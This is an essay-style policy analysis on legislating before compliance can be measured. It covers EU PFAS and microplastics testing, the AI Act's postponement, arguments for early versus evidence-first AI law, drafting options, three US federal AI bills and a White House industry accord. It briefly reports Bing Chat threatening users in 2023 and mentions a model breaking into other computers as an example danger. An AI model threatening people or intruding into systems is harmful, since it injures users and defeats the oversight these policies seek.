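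Whether water complies can depend on the measuring method. Suppose a laboratory finds 400 nanograms of fluorine per litre. The guidelines multiply this by 1.45 to estimate the amount of PFAS, giving 580, which is over the limit. If a quarter of the fluorine came from other chemicals, the correct estimate would be 435, which is within the limit. A laboratory using the acid method on the same water might report only 300.

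It is also unclear whether "the totality of per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances" includes trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), a very small molecule that comes from pesticides and refrigerants, among other sources. The OECD added TFA to its definition of PFAS in 2021, after the EU had adopted the directive. TFA alone can exceed the limit of 500 nanograms per litre. The Commission recommends that laboratories measure it separately and report the total with and without it. The amount of TFA cannot be greater than a total that includes it, so laboratories that measure more TFA than total PFAS should mark the result as inconclusive.

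By issuing guidelines, the Commission therefore formally met the condition for the PFAS Total limit before anyone could measure PFAS Total accurately. The directive did not require, for example, that two laboratories get similar results from the same water.

The guidelines also let countries apply either limit or both. The two invented examples below show why this choice matters.

| Nanograms per litre | 20 listed PFAS | All PFAS | Sum of PFAS (limit 100) | PFAS Total (limit 500) |
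|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water A | 150 | 300 | Fails | Passes |
| Water B | 60 | 700 | Passes | Fails |

A country that applies only the PFAS Total limit would accept water A, which would have failed without the guidelines. A new measuring method can thus weaken protection, even though legislators added that limit to cover more chemicals.

In November 2026, auditors warned that the EU had failed to curb PFAS, according to Euronews' *EU has failed to curb harmful 'forever chemicals', auditors warn* (2026). The drinking water limits had applied for only ten months by then, so the warning is weak evidence about whether the limits work.

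### Counting microplastics

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Decision (EU) 2024/1441* (2024) sets out a more specific method for microplastics. A laboratory passes at least 1,000 litres of water through fine filters, then uses infrared or laser light to identify each particle's material. It reports the number of pieces per cubic metre by size, shape and type of plastic. The method leaves out anything smaller than 20 micrometres (20,000 nm).

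To test its procedure, a laboratory can add a known number of plastic particles to water and count how many it finds. The procedure is acceptable if the count is between 60% and 140% of the true number. Two laboratories could therefore count 60 and 140 particles in identical samples of 100, and both procedures would be acceptable. This level of accuracy is adequate for finding out whether a river or a treatment plant has a serious problem, but too low for a strict legal limit.

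A usable method does not by itself start monitoring. Before adding microplastics to the watch list, the Commission must find that they are likely to be in drinking water and could pose a risk to health. In 2024 it wrote that there was only limited conclusive evidence of harm. The first watch list, from April 2022, contained only two substances, both hormone-disrupting, according to AgencyIQ's *Commission issues methodology to measure microplastics in drinking water*.

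### Who decides when the duty starts

The Commission largely controls when these duties start. It consulted national governments on the PFAS guidelines but issued them itself. Its Joint Research Centre developed the microplastics method, according to the centre's *New methodology to measure microplastics in EU's drinking water*. Parliament and the Council could have blocked that method but had no power under the directive to write one themselves. A committee of national representatives also helps decide what goes on the watch list.

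If the Commission had never issued the PFAS guidelines, the limit for PFAS Total would never have applied. The directive gave the Commission a deadline but did not specify what would happen if the Commission missed it. The abandoned plan to tie AI deadlines to standards was safer in this respect, because the duties would have started on a fixed date even if the Commission had done nothing.

This gap was less dangerous because the limit on the 20 listed substances would have taken effect anyway. Microplastics have no such backup limit, only the general duty to investigate suspected dangers. Parliament or a national government could sue the Commission for failing to act, but winning would not guarantee a usable method, because the Commission could comply by issuing guidelines as inexact as those for PFAS Total.

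## Legislate now or wait: the arguments and the drafting options

The EU's drinking water law delayed one limit until the Commission had issued guidelines for measuring it, while the AI Act imposed its robustness duty without waiting for a measurement method. Supporters of early legislation fear that if lawmakers wait, rules will come too late to change the technology, but others prefer to wait because they fear companies and officials will have to guess what early rules mean.

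### The case for early law

David Collingridge described a problem of timing, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a new technology but cannot foresee the harm it will do. By the time they see the harm, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Before launching recruitment software, for example, a company could make it record the reasons for each rejection with a few weeks' work. Once 500 employers have connected the software to their own systems, the same change might take 500 separate projects.

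The Collingridge dilemma supports early law only if the law is easier to change than the technology. It may not be, because companies that have paid to comply with a rule have a reason to defend it. Collingridge himself recommended decisions that people can reverse easily and learn from quickly, rather than strict early rules. A duty to keep records fits that advice better than a compulsory technical design does.

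Another argument for legislating now is that legal duties create demand for measurement, since few companies will pay for a robustness test that nobody requires. But that demand will lead to a good method only if one is possible, someone pays to develop it, and companies don't prefer to do without it. A company that expects a low score has reason to prefer a vague duty. The Clean Air Act of 1970 is weak support, because engineers could already measure exhaust. The EU's definition of nanomaterials is better support, although the EU also paid for the research.

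Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that people who demand strong evidence before regulating are relying on a biased record, partly because companies decide what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users, and the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause. Some harms are also harder to study than others. Testers can easily spot an insult to an ethnic group but may miss a model's subtler associations.

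A lack of past disasters is weak evidence of safety. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. A shuttle with a one in ten chance of exploding on each flight would still complete nine in a row about 39% of the time (0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39).

Casper and colleagues distinguish rules on what developers may do with AI from rules on how they do it, or process rules. They argue that a lack of knowledge can justify postponing the first kind but is a reason to adopt process rules immediately, because process rules produce the missing knowledge. They list 15 of them, including registration of the most advanced models, outside risk assessments and incident reports. By their count, the EU had nine of the 15 fully in place in February 2025 and the United States had one.

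Their argument assumes that process rules impose little burden and that the resulting documents are informative. The first assumption is plausible for large developers, several of which had already promised to assess risks. The second is less certain, because a company can write a long report that avoids the worst findings. Casper and colleagues point out that lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers. They propose letting courts compare a defendant's documents with those of its competitors, so that an unusually thin risk assessment counts against the defendant. None of the seven jurisdictions they examined had such a rule.

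Other supporters of early law want more than documents. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other groups asked for binding government safety standards and compulsory independent audits. They argued that the summer's incidents had shown that companies cannot set their own rules. This is a good reason for the government to set the rules instead, but the letter does not explain how officials would measure whether a model was safe enough.

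### The case for waiting or for narrower law

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, and wrote that risk management should be "rooted in science and fact". Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, has argued that legislators should keep to existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of other computer systems. Casper and colleagues, who oppose this position, quote both men as examples of it. Waiting for evidence makes sense if the evidence will arrive without a law, but legislators could wait a long time if companies hold most of it and need not disclose it.

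The argument from legal certainty applies however dangerous AI is. If nobody can measure compliance with a duty, a company cannot know whether it complies, and an authority can treat similar products differently. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a research institute, warned that immature standards could make compliance with the AI Act expensive and enforcement inconsistent.

Large companies can afford this uncertainty more easily. Spending €300,000 on lawyers and engineers to work out how to test a product would take 10% of a start-up's annual sales of €3 million, but 0.03% of a larger company's €1 billion. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, makes the same point about the AI Act and adds that complex, uncertain rules do not protect fundamental rights better. She also doubts that one standard can work for every sector, because a standard that suits healthcare may be almost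 meaningless for education.

Repealing or postponing a vague law does not by itself make companies' duties clear. A start-up in a place with no AI law can still be sued for discrimination or negligence. The negligence standard of "reasonable care" is no more precise than "appropriate robustness", although courts have interpreted it in many more cases.

Raposo also criticizes the postponement of the AI Act's duties. She thinks the Act's faults are in its design and that the delay only prolongs uncertainty. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* objects to the postponement because it argues that the Commission should have supported the existing law with guidance, resources and timely standards. Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, points out that the Act can legally apply without standards but not without national authorities to enforce it. She therefore considers the member states'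 delays a more substantial cause of the postponement.

Early law can also give false assurance. Suppose a hospital's own trial would catch 80 of 100 faulty AI systems, while an official check based on a poor method would catch 30. If the hospital keeps its trial and the two checks miss faults independently, together they will catch 86. If it drops the trial because the product has a certificate, the official check alone will catch 30. The law could therefore improve safety or greatly reduce it, depending on whether customers keep testing. The danger is smaller for people who could never have tested the product, such as job applicants assessed by recruitment software.

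Finally, an early test can become hard to replace because companies design products for it, laboratories buy equipment for it, and officials want results they can compare with last year's. The updated collection of tests that Tamponi and colleagues propose would reduce this risk, but only if somebody has the authority to remove an old test that companies have learned to pass.

### Law that first produces evidence

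After his veto, Newsom asked three academics to lead a report on how California should govern the most advanced models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) takes a middle position. It supports no particular bill but recommends policies that generate evidence, such as publication requirements, whistleblower protections, outside evaluation and reporting of harmful events. It also recommends that legislators use simulations, adversarial tests and lessons from other industries, because the science of testing AI is immature.

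Bommasani and colleagues want early choices to be flexible because they shape later ones. Where a law sets a threshold, such as an amount of computing power, legislators should provide a way to change the number and, if necessary, to replace computing power with a different measure.

This is close to the process rules that Casper and colleagues want. The remaining disagreement is about the burden of proof for stricter measures. In 2024 Bommasani and others wrote that legislators should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal" policy. Casper and colleagues replied that calls for more evidence had helped the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delay regulation. They also said that five of the article's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies. Such ties are a reason for caution, but they don't make the argument wrong.

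The middle position assumes that the evidence will be comparable across companies and will arrive in time, but neither is certain. If company A has ten incidents and detects nine, while company B has 40 and detects four, A will report more than twice as many as B despite being safer. To compare their reports, a regulator would need to know how well each company detects incidents. And if the first serious incident is a catastrophe, a law that mainly collects evidence will produce it too late to prevent that catastrophe.

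### Drafting options when no method exists

Legislators can choose duties that depend less on a missing measurement method. The table gives an example of each main option.

| Option | Example | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publication and incident reports | California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| Publication and incident reports | New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 |
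| Liability after harm | Federal SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft |
| Licence before release | Federal MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate |
| Access for outside evaluators | Federal SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft |
| Supervised trials | National sandboxes under the EU AI Act | Due by August 2027 |
| Expiry date | Three-year override of state laws in the Great American AI Act | June 2026 draft, since replaced by another bill |
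| Public measurement institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Operating, with proposals to establish it by statute |

**Publication and incident reports.** SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The RAISE Act imposes similar duties but sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Officials can check whether a document exists and when a report arrived without measuring the model's safety. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as an attempt to escape an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench bad policy and acting late may leave people exposed to serious risks. The law lets companies design their own risk management and gives public bodies the means to verify what they report. Singer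 and colleagues think California still needs more capacity to evaluate models, and without it the verification will be weak.

**Liability.** A court deciding who pays for a hacked database needs evidence about that one event, not a general robustness score. Despite this advantage, liability has two gaps. If developers are liable only for carelessness, the court must still decide how much testing was enough. Developers also cannot pay more than they own. A 1% chance of €100 billion in damage is an expected harm of €1 billion, but a company worth €10 billion has an expected loss of only €100 million, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Compulsory insurance would help, although insurers would also have trouble estimating the 1%.

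**Licensing.** Under a licence, the developer needs permission before release, so uncertainty delays the product. Officials can rely on expert judgement where there is no test, but they will wrongly approve some models and wrongly reject others. Say that five of 100 models are dangerous and experts judge each model correctly 80% of the time. They will stop four of the five dangerous models, but also 19 of the 95 safe ones. That may be worthwhile if a dangerous model could kill thousands of people, but not if the harm would be minor. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts that OpenAI openly supported licensing for powerful models in 2023, before the political mood turned against regulation.

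**Outside evaluators.** Even without an agreed scale of safety, an evaluator with good access can find a specific danger, such as a model that breaks into other computers. But two evaluators may use different tests, and a company that chooses and pays its evaluator can look for a lenient one. A law can limit these problems by requiring evaluators to publish what access they had, what methods they used and what they found, as Casper and colleagues propose.

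In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops or tests a product for a limited time under a plan agreed with an authority. For example, they can try several robustness tests on recruitment software and see which ones predict its failures in use. Raposo doubts that many companies will volunteer. A company that follows the plan in good faith avoids administrative fines, but it remains liable for harm and gets little else in return. Even if many companies joined, officials would mostly learn about those willing to be observed. The Digital Omnibus postponed the deadline for national sandboxes by a year and added an EU-level sandbox, run by the AI Office, that gives priority to smaller companies.

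**Review and expiry dates.** A review date is a weak safeguard if nothing happens when officials miss it. The European Commission promised to review its definition of nanomaterials by December 2014 but did not adopt the revised version until June 2022. An expiry date is stronger because the law lapses if legislators do nothing. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a House draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, after which Congress would have had to act again to extend the override. For a safety duty, however, expiry could reward companies that delay until the duty lapses. It might be better for the duty to continue until legislators replace it.

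Public research at measurement institutes is the only one of these options that directly aims to produce the missing method for verifying compliance. The Great American AI Act would have given CAISI a statutory basis and a director to oversee evaluations, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Another bill would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can develop their successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. That bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development.

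An institute does not protect anyone while its research is under way, so legislators would have to combine it with other duties, and the order in which they introduce these measures matters. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's proposal for a federal law on this point. The risk evaluations, comparable reports and audits that the proposal would require all depend on methods that do not yet exist. A statute could start by requiring access and incident reports, pay for research on methods, and add pass marks later.

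### Three federal bills

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three substantial bills on the most advanced models, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The bills divide this work differently.

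| Bill | What the statute requires | What the government decides | Who tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Oversight without binding federal safety standards | Whether to block a dangerous model | Independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Whether to approve each model | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act | Compliance with government standards, and liability for unintended harm to others | The safety standards, and whether to block a model | Government evaluators inside companies |

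The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill in July. That version applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an explainer on the bill, a "large" developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have had to publish a safety framework and be audited yearly. The sponsors argued that this would spare smaller companies, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. The spending threshold answers the objection about large firms' advantage, and accountants can measure spending. But a developer that built an equally dangerous model for $900 million would have avoided the audit.

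Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the licensing bill. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A statute could at least specify who decides and what reasons they must give, which matters when the decision rests on judgement.

The SAFE AI Act's sponsors, two Democrats and one Republican, released an outline on 19 November and a draft text on 2 December. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs promises civil penalties and emergency powers, and says the bill is built to adapt as the technology changes.

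Under one provision, CAISI could require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the resources they put into development. A limit on resources such as computing power is fairly easy to check, but a limit on capability growth is not, because there is no agreed scale for capability. For example, if a model's test score rises from 90% to 95%, the score has grown by about 6% but the error rate has halved.

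All three bills leave the hardest question, how dangerous is too dangerous, to officials or evaluators. This is sensible when legislators cannot answer it themselves, because a regulator can change its tests without a new vote in Congress, but the tests still have to be developed. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only 18 months after it passed, which would give the regulator time to prepare. If Congress passed it in March 2027, they would begin around September 2028. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay far too long given the speed of AI development. The Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model in an emergency would apply almost immediately, so for over a year the main protection would be one official's judgement.

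### The White House accord

The Trump administration has taken a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026 the president signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president presented it as a sign that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

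The accord had no deadlines until officials met the companies on 3 December. By 31 December, each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Companies face no penalties for missing these dates.

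Internal controls are a company's own rules and checks, such as who may approve a release or stop a training run. Minimum standards for them could arrive quickly because writing them doesn't require measuring how safe a model is. An auditor could confirm that two managers must approve every release, but not that they approved only safe models. The auditors are also due a month before the standards, so at first they will have to choose their own criteria or use the company's.
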